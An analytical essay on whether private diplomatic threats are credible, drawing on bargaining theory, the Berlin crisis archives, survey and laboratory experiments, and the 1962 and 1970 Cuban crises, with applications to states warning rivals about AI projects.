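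A private warning about an AI project could likewise lead the rival to hurry or to prepare sabotage of its own. A sender that didn't intend to act would be foolish to risk this, so the warning is some evidence that it does intend to. The evidence is weaker if the rival is already working as fast as it can and already expects sabotage, because the sender then risks little by giving the warning.

Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XI-16*, debate a later book in which Trager developed these ideas. One participant, Brian Rathbun, asks why a rational government would damage a whole relationship over a single threat when it would also hurt itself. For example, a butcher whose car you have scratched can still profit from selling you his best meat. Rathbun thinks the mechanism works in practice because people are spiteful, and that Trager's theory implicitly relies on this.

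Trager replies that spite is unnecessary. A state that refuses to give up its nuclear programme under threat of war has good reason to look for a powerful protector or to strike first. This seems right for demands about weapons, because the target has something specific to prepare for.

Todd Hall points out that European diplomats before 1914 shared rules and expectations that later governments might not. Russia understood Bismarck's faint hint because both courts were used to reading such hints. Washington and Beijing share much less of this training, so either might mistake such a vague message for a courtesy.

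### Why a resolved state might stay silent

If threats provoke preparations, a state that intends to act may do better to say nothing. François de Callières, a French writer on diplomacy, advised in 1716 that a prince should threaten only just before attacking, so that the victim would have no time to find allies. Trager gives the example of Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. He thinks that if Israel had first told Iraq to stop building or be bombed, Iraq would most likely have readied its air defences. Israel would then have had to accept the reactor or attack a prepared enemy.

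Strong states here pretend to be weak, the reverse of the bluffing in most theories of crisis bargaining. This can cause what Trager calls diplomatically avoidable wars, in which the target might have given in if it had known that the sender was serious. The sender never makes the demand because it thinks the target is unlikely to give in and doesn't want to lose the advantage of surprise.

When the target looks fairly likely to resist, a sender's behavior in Trager's model depends on its resolve. The most resolved senders attack without warning. Those with slightly less resolve threaten and follow through, the next group threatens but would back down, and the least resolved stay silent and do nothing. Silence could therefore come from either extreme, and in one of Trager's simulations the target's estimate of the chance that a silent sender will fight drops only slightly, from 14% to 13%.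 A target that receives a warning can infer that the sender is not in the most resolved group, because that group would have attacked without one.

The Osirak example is weaker than it looks, since nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had threatened it directly. It still shows that a sender benefits from silence when it has a single attack that will probably succeed if the target is unprepared and probably fail if it is ready. A cyberattack through an undiscovered software flaw is one such attack, because a warned engineer might find the flaw and fix it. A sender with many ways to damage a data centre would lose less by giving a warning.

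### Asking for a lot

The content of a demand can also reveal how serious the sender is. In 1859 Piedmont, a kingdom in north-western Italy, was encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces, and Austria demanded that it demobilise its army. Austria rejected a compromise under which Piedmont would disarm and Austria would pull its troops back from the border, and insisted that Piedmont disarm alone. The British ambassador in Vienna, Lord Loftus, heard this through private channels and concluded that Austria would not accept any compromise. He was right, and Austria invaded Piedmont that April.

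*How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) explains why such an inference can be sound. Austria knew that Piedmont was much more likely to accept the compromise than the larger demand. By demanding more, Austria gave up a good chance of getting part of what it wanted without a fight. A government willing to settle for that part would have been strange to do this.

To apply the argument to an AI project, suppose an envoy can demand either inspections or a complete halt. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the sender thinks there is a 70% chance the rival would accept inspections and a 30% chance it would accept a halt. A bluffing sender, which will do nothing if the rival refuses, values inspections at 6 and a halt at 10. Demanding inspections is then worth 4.2 to it on average and demanding a halt only 3, so it demands inspections. A sender that will sabotage the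 project unless it stops has little use for inspections alone, so it demands a halt. The rival can infer from that demand that the sender is serious.

The inference fails if the rival seems too willing to comply. If a demand for a halt had a 50% chance of success, it would be worth 5 to the bluffer, who would then make the same demand as the serious sender. Trager's argument holds only if a large demand is less likely to succeed than a small one, even when the target believes the threat. A compromise must also leave both sides better off than a fight would, since otherwise a bluffer gives up nothing by asking for more.

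The Gulf War of 1991 offers another example. By late February, Iraq had offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and the rest of Kuwait in 21. The United States insisted on two days for the city and seven for the rest, which would have forced the Iraqis to abandon much of their equipment. Iraq was fairly sure that the Americans would fight to free Kuwait, but not that they would fight over the timetable. On 23 February the United States told the Soviet Union privately that it would not accept the Iraqi schedule, and the Soviets passed this on. Iraq had reason to believe the Americans because they had turned down a withdrawal that they could probably have had without a ground war. But Iraq also had plenty of other evidence, including five weeks of bombing and a huge army across the border, so it is hard to say how much the demand added.

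Marcus Holmes, another participant in the roundtable, questions whether both sides will agree on what counts as a large demand. A six-month pause in training might look modest to a government worried about safety but like surrender to one that believes it is in a race. He also notes that a demand shows only what the sender wants now. In a dispute that lasts for years, as disputes over nuclear programmes often do, the target may doubt that the sender will still feel the same way when it is time to act.

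### Risking an accident

Schelling also wrote about brinkmanship, which relies on threats that nobody would carry out on purpose. He compared two nuclear powers to climbers roped together near a cliff. One climber cannot credibly threaten to throw the other off, because both would fall. But he can show how much he cares about winning an argument by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip.

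A private threat can also be credible if it prolongs a dispute and creates a crisis in which mistakes are more likely, because a leader who accepts that danger probably cares a great deal about the outcome. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy reasoned that if he threatened to destroy the Soviet missiles in four days, the Soviets might threaten to act in three, and each side's deadline could push the other to move sooner.

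A quiet conversation does little by itself to raise the risk of accidental war. That risk comes mainly from what follows, such as forces on alert or a deadline that leaves no time to check a false alarm. Schelling's argument that a shared risk of war can make a threat credible therefore gives a rival little reason to believe a private message with no deadline and no movement of forces.

### What a sender can add in private

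A sender can make a private threat more convincing without announcing it by adding something that is harder for a bluffer to do than for a resolved sender. The added burden can be small. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, messages start to carry some information as soon as sending them is slightly harder for one kind of sender than for another.

The envoy could show the rival evidence, such as satellite images of the data centre or a document from inside the project. This would prove that the sender knows about the project and perhaps that it can reach it. But the rival may then identify the source or close any security hole the evidence reveals, and the sender would lose both its view of the project and a means of attacking it. A bluffer would lose less than a sender that intends to carry out its threat, because it never planned to use the hole for sabotage, so the evidence is a better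 sign of the sender's capability than of its intent.

A visible readiness measure is stronger evidence of willingness. The rival's intelligence services may notice that forces have gone on alert even if neither government mentions it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, advised against lowering the alert that day because the Soviets would notice at once. But he wanted Strategic Air Command's bombers to stand down as soon as possible because the alert was using up many spare parts. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode to show that such measures both inform an adversary and consume resources. They are ordinarily convincing because they consume those resources whether or not the threat works, and they have to consume enough to put off a bluffer.

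Sawada and colleagues propose a less burdensome method. Before a crisis, a government could commit itself, through a law or an automated system, to take a particular measure if its resolve turned out to be high. The measure could then impose almost no burden, because the government could no longer choose to fake it. But somebody has to assess the government's resolve honestly, and a government that wanted to bluff would try to influence the result. Any readiness measure is also harder to use when the threat is cyber sabotage, because hackers preparing an attack have nothing as visible as bombers on a runway, and showing the rival their preparations could spoil the attack.

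The sender can also offer something in return. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* shows how playing down one issue can strengthen a threat over another, citing Kennedy's remark to Khrushchev at Vienna that they were not then talking about Laos, where the two sides were also at odds. In his example with two disputes, the target first thinks there is a 60% chance that the sender would fight over a given one. If the sender says that the first is worth a fight and the second is not, the target becomes certain that it would fight over the first, because a sender that cared about neither would do better to claim that it cared about both. If the sender claims that both are worth a fight, the target's estimate that it will fight unless it gets both rises from 36% to only 69%.

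A government demanding that a rival halt an AI project could, for instance, drop a trade complaint or accept the same limits on its own laboratories. Dropping the complaint would mean giving up whatever it might have won. Accepting the limits would slow the government's own research, and the rival might take the offer as a sign that the government was falling behind. The government would also have to let the rival check that its laboratories were keeping to the limits, since a promise of restraint that nobody can verify would not make the demand more credible.

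## What do archives and experiments show about private and public threats?

Theorists disagree about whether a rival should find a private threat as convincing as a public one. The largest archival test uses the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. American, British and French forces held West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside communist East Germany. In November 1958 Khrushchev publicly threatened to give East Germany control of the access routes to the city unless those forces left within six months. He dropped that ultimatum within months and issued another in June 1961. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August, and in October Soviet and American tanks faced each other 100 yards apart.

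Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used more than 18,000 declassified documents to work out which Soviet signals worried the White House. According to an April 2018 draft, they took Soviet officials' private statements from State Department cables, mostly from Bonn, Moscow and West Berlin, and public statements from CIA translations of Soviet broadcasts and press releases. They used White House papers from the Eisenhower and Kennedy libraries to see how American leaders and their staffs interpreted these signals. They also searched the *New York Times* for hostile material acts and found 91. In 81 of these, Soviet or East German forces stopped military convoys and transports.

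To code the text consistently, the researchers split it into 300-word passages and labelled several hundred from each collection by hand, according to whether each conveyed a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They then trained a classifier, a statistical model that learns which words go with which label, to score the rest. In a December 1963 cable, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complains in confidence that American soldiers threw stones and bottles at East German border guards, and suggests that such incidents could end in an armed clash. The classifier gave this an 89% chance of being a threat.

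Katagiri and Min compared the collections week by week. The White House produced more papers about Soviet resolve in weeks with more material acts or more private threats, while public statements made no clear difference. In the draft of their paper, a private threat from a senior Soviet official had about half the effect of a material act. The published figures are different, but the ranking is the same, with material acts first, private statements second and public statements last.

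Neither private nor public threats had much effect. By the draft's estimates, it took five or more private threats from senior officials to produce one White House paper expressing worry.

### Why private messages stood out

Katagiri and Min think private statements did better because they were less noisy. A public speech has several audiences, so the target has to guess which parts are meant for it. When President Richard Nixon appealed to the "silent majority" of Americans in 1969 to support his Vietnam policy, North Vietnam also heard the speech and accused him of undermining secret peace talks. A private message has one audience. In October 1961, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that their letters could be free of Cold War polemics because each would be writing only to the other.

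The Berlin documents fit this explanation. The classifier's scores varied more for public statements than for private ones, both at the height of the crisis in 1961 and in calmer periods. But the CIA translated Soviet broadcasts in bulk, whereas American diplomats chose what to cable home and presumably left out much of the small talk. The way they recorded the private messages may therefore account for some of the messages' clarity. Katagiri and Min repeat the analysis with statements from senior officials only, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

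The weekly comparison also can't prove that the private threats caused the worry, because a tense week could have produced both angry conversations in Moscow and anxious memos in Washington. But the results mostly held when White House papers were compared with the previous week's signals, which makes a causal effect more likely.

Katagiri and Min's study compares typical private statements with typical public ones, most of which were routine propaganda. It does not compare the same threat delivered both ways. Katagiri and Min accept that an unmistakable public threat could carry more weight than the same words in private, but they think such public threats are rare.

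Their own examples suggest that material acts can be misread too. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Nixon's government put American forces on high alert to show Moscow its resolve. Soviet leaders were puzzled, and many concluded that the alert was meant to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. A government that backs a private warning with a military alert may still have to explain privately what the alert is for.

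### What survey respondents believe

Surveys can vary how a leader delivers a threat while holding everything else constant, which is impossible with the Berlin archive. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (Takei 2024) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,203 Americans. Respondents judged imaginary crises whose features varied at random, so that the researcher could estimate how much each feature mattered. Both public and private threats made respondents think a country was more likely to stand firm. Public threats had a slightly larger effect, and their effect depended on domestic politics as audience cost theory predicts.

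Fearon's argument also requires the target to realise that the sender would suffer at home for backing down, but Khrushchev seems to have paid little attention to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this assumption on 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Respondents read that a foreign country objected to an American base in a neighbouring country. In some versions, the foreign country's leader threatened to remove the base by force if the United States did not withdraw, then did nothing when it refused. In others, the leader made no threat and did nothing.

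Respondents thought an empty threat would hurt the leader at home. The share who expected the country's people to approve of their leader's handling of the dispute was 29 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. Before learning how the dispute ended, respondents who read about a threat were also more likely to expect an attack, by 22 points if the country was a democracy and by 24 if it was a dictatorship. These increases were not statistically different, so a Chinese threat might convince Americans about as much as one from a democracy.

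The experiment did not include a private threat, so it cannot show how much of the 22 to 24 point effect came from making the threat public. Some of the effect probably came from the threat itself, since Takei's earlier experiment found that private threats also raise estimates of resolve.

Ordinary Americans are an imperfect substitute for the officials who would read a foreign government's warning. Takei and colleagues defend using them by citing a study by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and others on how people judge resolve. The study's results for the American public largely held for members of Israel's parliament. That is encouraging, but intelligence analysts, unlike legislators, might know the sender's record and have other evidence about what it is preparing to do.

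### Threats in the laboratory

*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter 2011) reports an experiment on what people did when they received private threats and had money at stake, whereas surveys record what people say they believe. The subjects, mostly undergraduates, played a game in which one defender meets eight challengers in turn. Each challenger enters the defender's territory or stays out, and the defender fights or gives way to those who enter. A third of defenders are strong and do better by fighting. The rest are weak and earn 160 points by giving way but only 70 by fighting. Challengers do not know which kind they face, but they can see what the defender did to earlier challengers.

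After five rounds of this game, the players started again with one change. The defender now had to tell each challenger either "I will fight" or "I will not fight". Only that challenger saw the message, so later challengers could not find out whether the defender had bluffed.

With the messages, the share of first challengers who entered fell by more than half. In theory the messages should have made no difference, because weak and strong defenders had the same reason to threaten. Defenders threatened 91% of the time, so even if every defender who declined to threaten was weak, a threat would raise the chance that the defender was strong only from 33% to about 37%.

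| Situation | Entered without a threat | Entered after a threat |
|---|---|---|
| First challenger | 83% | 38% |
| Second challenger, when the first had stayed out | 100% | 52% |
| Second challenger, when the defender had stood firm against the first | 26% | 12% |
| Later challengers, when the defender had already given way | 95% | 85% |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. From the third challenger on, threats no longer deterred challengers facing a defender who had not yet given way, and towards the end they seemed to make entry slightly more likely. By then challengers could judge defenders by the defenders' past actions.

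The challengers who believed the early threats were partly right. When weak defenders could send messages, they fought the first challenger 16 percentage points more often on average, even though fighting lost them points and nobody would have known if they had bluffed. Tingley and Walter suggest that some defenders may have disliked lying or wanted to be consistent. They also suggest that a threat showed that the defender understood the game, since a weak defender who understood it would fight early to scare off later challengers.

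These results warrant caution. Only 16 people played as challengers, and all of them played first without messages, so some of the change may have come from practice. Tingley and Walter think this is unlikely because behaviour had barely changed over the earlier rounds. Other experiments in which players had opposing interests found weaker effects. In one bargaining game, people behaved much the same whether or not they could talk. In another, lies and threats improved a player's results for a while, but the other player later punished the liar.

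A first warning about an AI project would in some ways resemble the first round, because the receiver would have no earlier AI warnings by which to judge the sender. But Washington and Beijing have watched each other in many other disputes, and each would probably use that history as the later challengers did. The experiment also tested deterrence rather than the harder task of compellence, since the students who stayed out had nothing to dismantle.

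### Why the results differ

Takei's survey slightly favours public threats, while the Berlin documents favour private ones. Both could be right, because survey respondents read a short description in which the threat is impossible to miss, whereas an official may see a speech as one item in a pile of cables or never see it at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that noticing a public threat raises an official's estimate of the sender's resolve by 12 points, and noticing a private one raises it by 10. If officials notice 30% of public threats and 90% of private ones, the average effect is 3.6 points for a public threat and 9 for a private one. A survey would measure the effects of 12 and 10 points, while archival research would measure something closer to 3.6 and 9.

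On this reading, the advantage of a private warning about an AI project is that the right people will read it and know it is meant for them. A public warning could be overlooked among everything else politicians say about AI to voters, investors and allies. The advantage shrinks if the public threat is as prominent as a televised ultimatum, which no foreign ministry would miss.

The studies also measure different things. Katagiri and Min counted documents in which officials seemed worried about Soviet resolve, so a threat that officials noticed but dismissed would barely affect the count. Takei asked people how likely a country was to stand firm. Tingley and Walter recorded decisions, but their participants were students who stood to lose a few dollars.

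The evidence on costly acts is also mixed. In an experiment by the political scientist Kai Quek, described by Takei and colleagues, more resolved senders were more willing to pay for a signal, but paying did not make receivers more likely to believe their threats. In Berlin, however, material acts had the largest effect, possibly because stopping a convoy both sent a signal and already interfered with Western access to the city.

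None of this research shows whether a threatened government complied. The White House could believe a Soviet threat and still refuse to leave Berlin, as it did. A rival could likewise believe a warning and continue its AI project if it valued the project highly enough.

### Threats missing from the record

Historians would struggle to settle the matter by counting how often private threats have worked, because a successful one may leave little trace. The target quietly drops its plan, the sender keeps its promise of secrecy, and there is no crisis to study. A threat that fails is more likely to lead to a confrontation, which brings investigations, memoirs and eventually the release of documents.

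The resulting error could be large. If governments made 100 private threats and 40 worked, historians who learned of a quarter of the successes and three-quarters of the failures would know of 10 successes and 45 failures, and would put the success rate at 18%. The bias could also run the other way, because officials like to take credit in their memoirs for warnings that worked and have less reason to mention bluffs that their rivals ignored. Historians who learned of three-quarters of the successes and a quarter of the failures would put the rate at 67%.

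Evidence on public threats has a similar problem. Takei and colleagues point out that opponents of a state known to have high audience costs may give in before a crisis begins, so the crises historians can study will understate the effect of those costs. This is one reason political scientists turned to experiments.

The Berlin study avoids part of the problem because Katagiri and Min used nearly everything in the Berlin files instead of picking out famous threats. Censors had blacked out passages in fewer than 1% of the documents. This approach was possible only because the crisis was decades old and the American government had released its papers. Because Katagiri and Min chose a dispute that was already a crisis, they could not find private warnings that had kept other disputes from becoming one. Their files also show only how Americans reacted to Soviet threats, not how the Kremlin reacted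 to American ones.

Even a complete archive would not always show why a government changed course. A leader who gives in to a private threat has good reason to tell colleagues that the project was too expensive or had technical problems, and the minutes may record only that explanation.

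## What did private messages achieve in the Cuban crises of 1962 and 1970?

Private messages failed to prevent the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but helped to end it. In 1970 a private warning helped to settle a smaller dispute, over a Soviet submarine base in Cuba. The 1962 crisis left a fuller record of private messages than most confrontations do, because President Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings and American and Soviet envoys wrote separate reports of the same conversations.

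### The warnings of September 1962

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships carried large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. On 4 September Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. He later recalled telling Dobrynin that placing missiles in Cuba would have the gravest consequences. Dobrynin replied that it would never happen. Robert Kennedy doubted this and suggested a public statement, which the president issued that day.

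In it the president listed the anti-aircraft missiles, torpedo boats and technicians that American intelligence had found. He said there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles, but that if there were, "the gravest issues would arise". On 13 September he told a press conference that the United States would do whatever it had to if Cuba became a significant offensive base for the Soviet Union.

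The private warning came only hours before a public one on 4 September with much the same wording, so it is hard to separate their effects. Neither stopped the deployment. Khrushchev had decided in May to send the missiles, and the first ones reached Cuba within days of the public warning. To comply, he would have had to turn ships around and explain himself to his colleagues and to Fidel Castro. Kennedy was therefore attempting compellence, which means making a rival reverse something already under way, though he thought he was deterring Khrushchev from starting it. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, said years later that Kennedy drew the line where he did because he did not expect the Soviets to cross it.

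The warnings were late, but Khrushchev still had time to stop. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes the transcript of a White House meeting on 18 October at which a photo analyst, Arthur Lundahl, described two sites that seemed meant for longer-range missiles. On 29 August, workers had barely broken ground at one and had not touched the other. Nearly all the building there came after the warnings. According to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, Khrushchev reacted to the 4 September statement by adding short-range nuclear weapons to the shipments. The statement may also have reassured him, because Kennedy had said he knew of no offensive missiles.

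The public warnings had more effect on Kennedy. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel, 2023) recounts that he was puzzled when he learned of the missiles on 16 October, because he thought his press statement had been so clear. Two days later McNamara, the defense secretary, argued that the missiles did not change the military balance at all and that the problem was political. Kennedy agreed that after his statement he had to act, or the alliance would disintegrate. This was an audience cost, and the audience included America's allies as well as its voters. A purely private warning would have left Kennedy freer to tolerate the missiles, but Republican senators were already demanding action over Cuba.

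### False assurances

Before the crisis, the Kennedys had some reason to trust their back channel. Since 1961 Robert Kennedy had often met Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington under cover as a journalist. According to an editor's note to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962), Bolshakov passed on a request from Khrushchev in June 1962 that the United States withdraw about 5,000 troops from Thailand, and President Kennedy agreed. He kept the promise, though neither side had put it in writing.

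In early October Bolshakov brought Robert Kennedy another message from Khrushchev, who claimed that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. By then the missiles had been there for weeks. Dobrynin had given the same assurance, and had also promised that Khrushchev would cause no incident before the November congressional elections.

President Kennedy revealed the missiles on television on 22 October, and the next evening Robert Kennedy went to the Soviet embassy to complain to Ambassador Dobrynin. He said the president had relied on Soviet assurances when he told Americans that the weapons were defensive. Dobrynin answered that, as far as he knew, there were still no missiles in Cuba (Robert Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy*).

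Dobrynin probably believed his own denial, because Moscow had not told him about the missiles. A government can make a false denial more convincing by giving it to an envoy who believes it. An ambassador might know just as little about a secret AI project at home, so even an honest denial would be weak evidence that no such project exists.

The back channel also caused honest misunderstandings. On 29 September the president discussed a letter in which Khrushchev seemed to think Washington would accept a long moratorium on some nuclear tests. *Meeting on the Soviet Union*, the edited transcript of that day's discussion, traces the mistake to a private conversation between Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin, and suggests that a careless remark was enough to cause it.

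### The private approach that Kennedy rejected

On 17 October, after learning of the missiles, Kennedy's advisers considered telling Khrushchev and Castro to remove them and attacking if they refused, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that a warning would give the Soviets time to make the missiles operational.

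Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist who was about to become ambassador to France, wanted to try diplomacy first. In a note that Secretary of State Dean Rusk read to the group on 18 October, he proposed a private letter to Khrushchev that would make clear the United States was serious. If the reply was unsatisfactory, Bohlen thought the United States should declare war on Cuba. He saw no danger in writing if the decision to remove the missiles was firm, because a Khrushchev willing to start a nuclear war over them would also do so after a surprise attack. He also thought the letter would help justify American action to the allies.

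Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, added that Khrushchev would have to show the letter to his colleagues, who might restrain him. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, compared an attack without warning to Pearl Harbor and thought it essential to give Khrushchev 24 hours. He admitted that this might not offer a real way out.

The objections to a warning were mostly about what Khrushchev would do with the time it gave him. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon asked what reply could satisfy the Americans, since Khrushchev might promise to take the missiles out "sometime" and then do the opposite. Rusk answered that they could check. John McCone, the director of the CIA, expected Khrushchev to draw them into long negotiations while work on the missile sites continued. He also pointed out that Moscow had not yet declared the sites Soviet bases, and that if a warning led it to do so, an American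 attack on them would become an attack on the Soviet Union.

Kennedy worried that Khrushchev would answer a warning with an ultimatum of his own over Berlin. He thought the Soviets might accept an action already taken more easily than a threat, much as the West had accepted their suppression of the Hungarian revolt in 1956. McNamara thought a warning was unlikely to make force unnecessary, and that once they gave one, Khrushchev would outmanoeuvre them. Sorensen later recalled that he tried to draft a letter to Khrushchev but found no wording that Khrushchev could not turn to his advantage.

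These objections were strongest if the next step was an air strike, which depended on surprise. A naval blockade did not, so the objections weakened as opinion moved towards one. The case for a secret approach weakened too, because the blockade itself gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October and also sent Khrushchev a private letter, telling him that he had not correctly understood the will and determination of the United States. Kennedy kept the private message from Bohlen's plan but combined it with a public commitment and warships.

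### What Kennedy did not tell Gromyko

Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on the afternoon of 18 October, before deciding on the blockade. That morning Rusk had suggested reading Gromyko part of the 4 September statement to see whether he would lie, and had advised against revealing American plans until they had a message ready for Khrushchev.

Gromyko read out a prepared text on Cuba, according to the American record (JFK: The Last Speech's *Memorandum of Conversation with Andrei Gromyko* (1962)). He told Kennedy that the Soviet Union was only helping Cuba to defend itself and develop its economy. Kennedy replied that he had no intention of invading Cuba and would have assured Khrushchev of this if asked. He called the situation perhaps the most dangerous since the Second World War and read out the 4 September statement, including the line about the gravest issues.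 He did not mention the photographs, though he later told a visitor that they had been in his desk drawer throughout.

Kennedy read the statement partly as a test, but Gromyko told Moscow that Kennedy had read it to confirm that he believed the Soviet assurances (Gromyko, 1962, *Cable from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko on 18 October 1962 meeting*). Garthoff, in *Russian Foreign Ministry*, discusses a Soviet report from this time, when the missiles were still secret, that described the situation as "completely satisfactory". Kennedy had repeated his warning in person, but it apparently did not alarm the Soviets.

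On 23 October, Dobrynin said he could not understand why the president had not told Gromyko what he knew. Robert Kennedy answered that Gromyko already knew the facts, and that his denials had shocked the president so much that an honest conversation seemed pointless. He did not mention that the president had still been choosing between a blockade and an attack, and that telling Gromyko would have let Khrushchev move first.

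### The meeting of 27 October

Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter on 26 October suggesting that the Soviet Union could remove its forces if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Framel quotes Kennedy asking, "Why wouldn't they say it in private if they were serious?" Thompson also thought the private letter was the better guide to Khrushchev's views. But Kennedy had foreseen a trade. A week earlier he had been ready to give up the missiles in Turkey and Italy (JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962)).

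That day, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy decided to accept the first letter's terms openly and meet the second letter's demand secretly. He sent his brother to deliver the secret part of his reply. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected several participants' accounts of what followed.

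Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about 7.15 in the evening, and they met alone at the Justice Department half an hour later. Kennedy began with the U-2, saying that American planes would keep flying over Cuba and would fire back if attacked, which could start a chain of events that nobody could stop. He then made his demand about the missile bases and asked for an answer the next day. When Dobrynin asked what the United States was offering, Kennedy described the pledge not to invade, and Dobrynin then asked about Turkey.

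Dobrynin's and Robert Kennedy's reports differ most on the answer to that question. Dobrynin cabled his to Moscow that night. Kennedy (1962) wrote his three days later, in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*.

| | Robert Kennedy's memo | Dobrynin's cable |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A commitment to remove the bases | Agreement to stop work on the bases and make the weapons unusable under international control |
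| Time limit | The next day; not an ultimatum but "a statement of fact" | The next day if possible; a request, not an ultimatum |
| Threat | If the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would | The Americans would remove the bases, in the extreme case by bombing them |
| Jupiters in Turkey | No deal was possible; a crossed-out sentence adds that the matter could be resolved in four or five months | The president was ready to agree; removal would take four or five months and he could say nothing publicly |

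Dobrynin's version of the Turkish promise is the more reliable because American evidence supports it, though an ambassador might exaggerate a concession he had won. Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*, admitted in 1989 that the diaries behind it were very explicit about the deal and that he had cut this out to protect the secret. A historian of the White House tapes, writing for History News Network, also considers the book unreliable on the advisers' meetings.

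The two reports of the threat differ mainly in tone. In Dobrynin's account, Robert Kennedy said that the Soviet Union would undoubtedly respond to bombing by attacking somewhere in Europe, and that some American generals were "itching for a fight". The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein point out that the remark about Europe weakened the threat, because it showed how much the Americans expected to suffer if they carried it out. They think Kennedy was asking for help in avoiding a war as well as threatening one. His warning about a chain reaction also resembles Schelling's brinkmanship.

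Khrushchev's memoirs contain a more dramatic version, in which Robert Kennedy feared that the army might overthrow the president. Rusk later said that Khrushchev had either misunderstood or deliberately misused what Robert Kennedy had said. Dobrynin's cable mentions hot-headed generals but no coup. Khrushchev may have misremembered the report, since he was paraphrasing it years later.

### What secrecy did for each side

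On 28 October Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would dismantle the missiles. In Kurizaki's theory secrecy protects the target, but here the target retreated publicly and the sender made a concession in secret.

Kennedy's promise to remove the missiles from Turkey had to stay secret because NATO had formally approved them. His brother Robert told Dobrynin that announcing their removal under Soviet pressure would tear the alliance apart. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled that even some of the president's close advisers might have seen the promise as betraying an ally. The nine men who knew about it agreed to tell no one else, and Robert was to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the promise would cancel it.

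Khrushchev could cite the promise to remove the Jupiter missiles to his colleagues in the Soviet leadership, as Sorensen later explained. He could also tell the public that he had protected Cuba from invasion. But he couldn't publicly claim credit for the missiles' removal, so most of the world thought he had simply lost. When his colleagues removed him from office in 1964, Cuba was among their complaints.

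Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing. On 29 October Dobrynin brought a letter linking the Turkish missiles to Cuba to Robert Kennedy, who gave it back the next day. According to Dobrynin, Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding but feared that such a letter might surface one day and ruin his political career. He wrote in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (National Security Archive, 1962) that he had told Dobrynin there could never be any deal, but also that he expected a satisfactory solution within four or five months. Dobrynin took the letter back because he thought insisting would only weaken the promise.

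The United States removed the Jupiters by April 1963. Moscow had no document it could use to enforce the promise, but it could have embarrassed the Kennedys by talking. American officials kept denying a deal until 1989, so for a generation many people believed that threats alone had made Khrushchev withdraw.

The secret promise's effect on Khrushchev's decision is less certain. Framel notes that histories disagree about whether he agreed to withdraw before or after he learned of it. He had also received reports that American forces were on high alert and that hospitals were preparing for casualties. If he had already decided to withdraw, the promise made the retreat easier to defend but did not cause it. Framel concludes that private signals sometimes mattered in the crisis, but worked together with public ones.

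### The submarine base at Cienfuegos

In September 1970 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed new Soviet activity in Cienfuegos Bay, on Cuba's southern coast. Kissinger told President Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the site was probably a submarine base. The photographs showed a submarine tender (a ship that supplies and repairs submarines) anchored beside four new buoys, with nets across the approach to the basin. A base there would let Soviet missile submarines spend more time near the American coast and less time travelling home.

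It was unclear whether the 1962 settlement forbade this. Kennedy and Khrushchev had argued about land-based missiles, and their understanding was never a treaty. The two governments had privately reaffirmed it only that August. Relations over Cuba were not wholly hostile at the time. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII* (2006) reproduces a memo in which Kissinger told Nixon that a Coast Guard cutter had gone to escort a Soviet tanker because of a suspected plot by Cuban exiles.

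In *The Submarines of September*, Haney (1996) writes that Kissinger wanted to confront Moscow quickly, while Nixon preferred to wait until after a trip to Europe. Officials prepared answers for the press in case the story leaked, and on 25 September Kissinger passed on Nixon's order that nobody comment or speculate beyond them (the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*). The story came out in a *New York Times* column that day, and a Pentagon spokesman then gave reporters the details.

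Kissinger told the press that the United States would take a Soviet base very seriously but was not yet sure there was one. That evening he met Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador. According to his memoirs, Kissinger said privately that the Americans had no doubt about the base and could not accept it. He explained that he had left the question open in public so that Moscow could withdraw without a confrontation. If the ships left, Washington would treat the affair as a training exercise.

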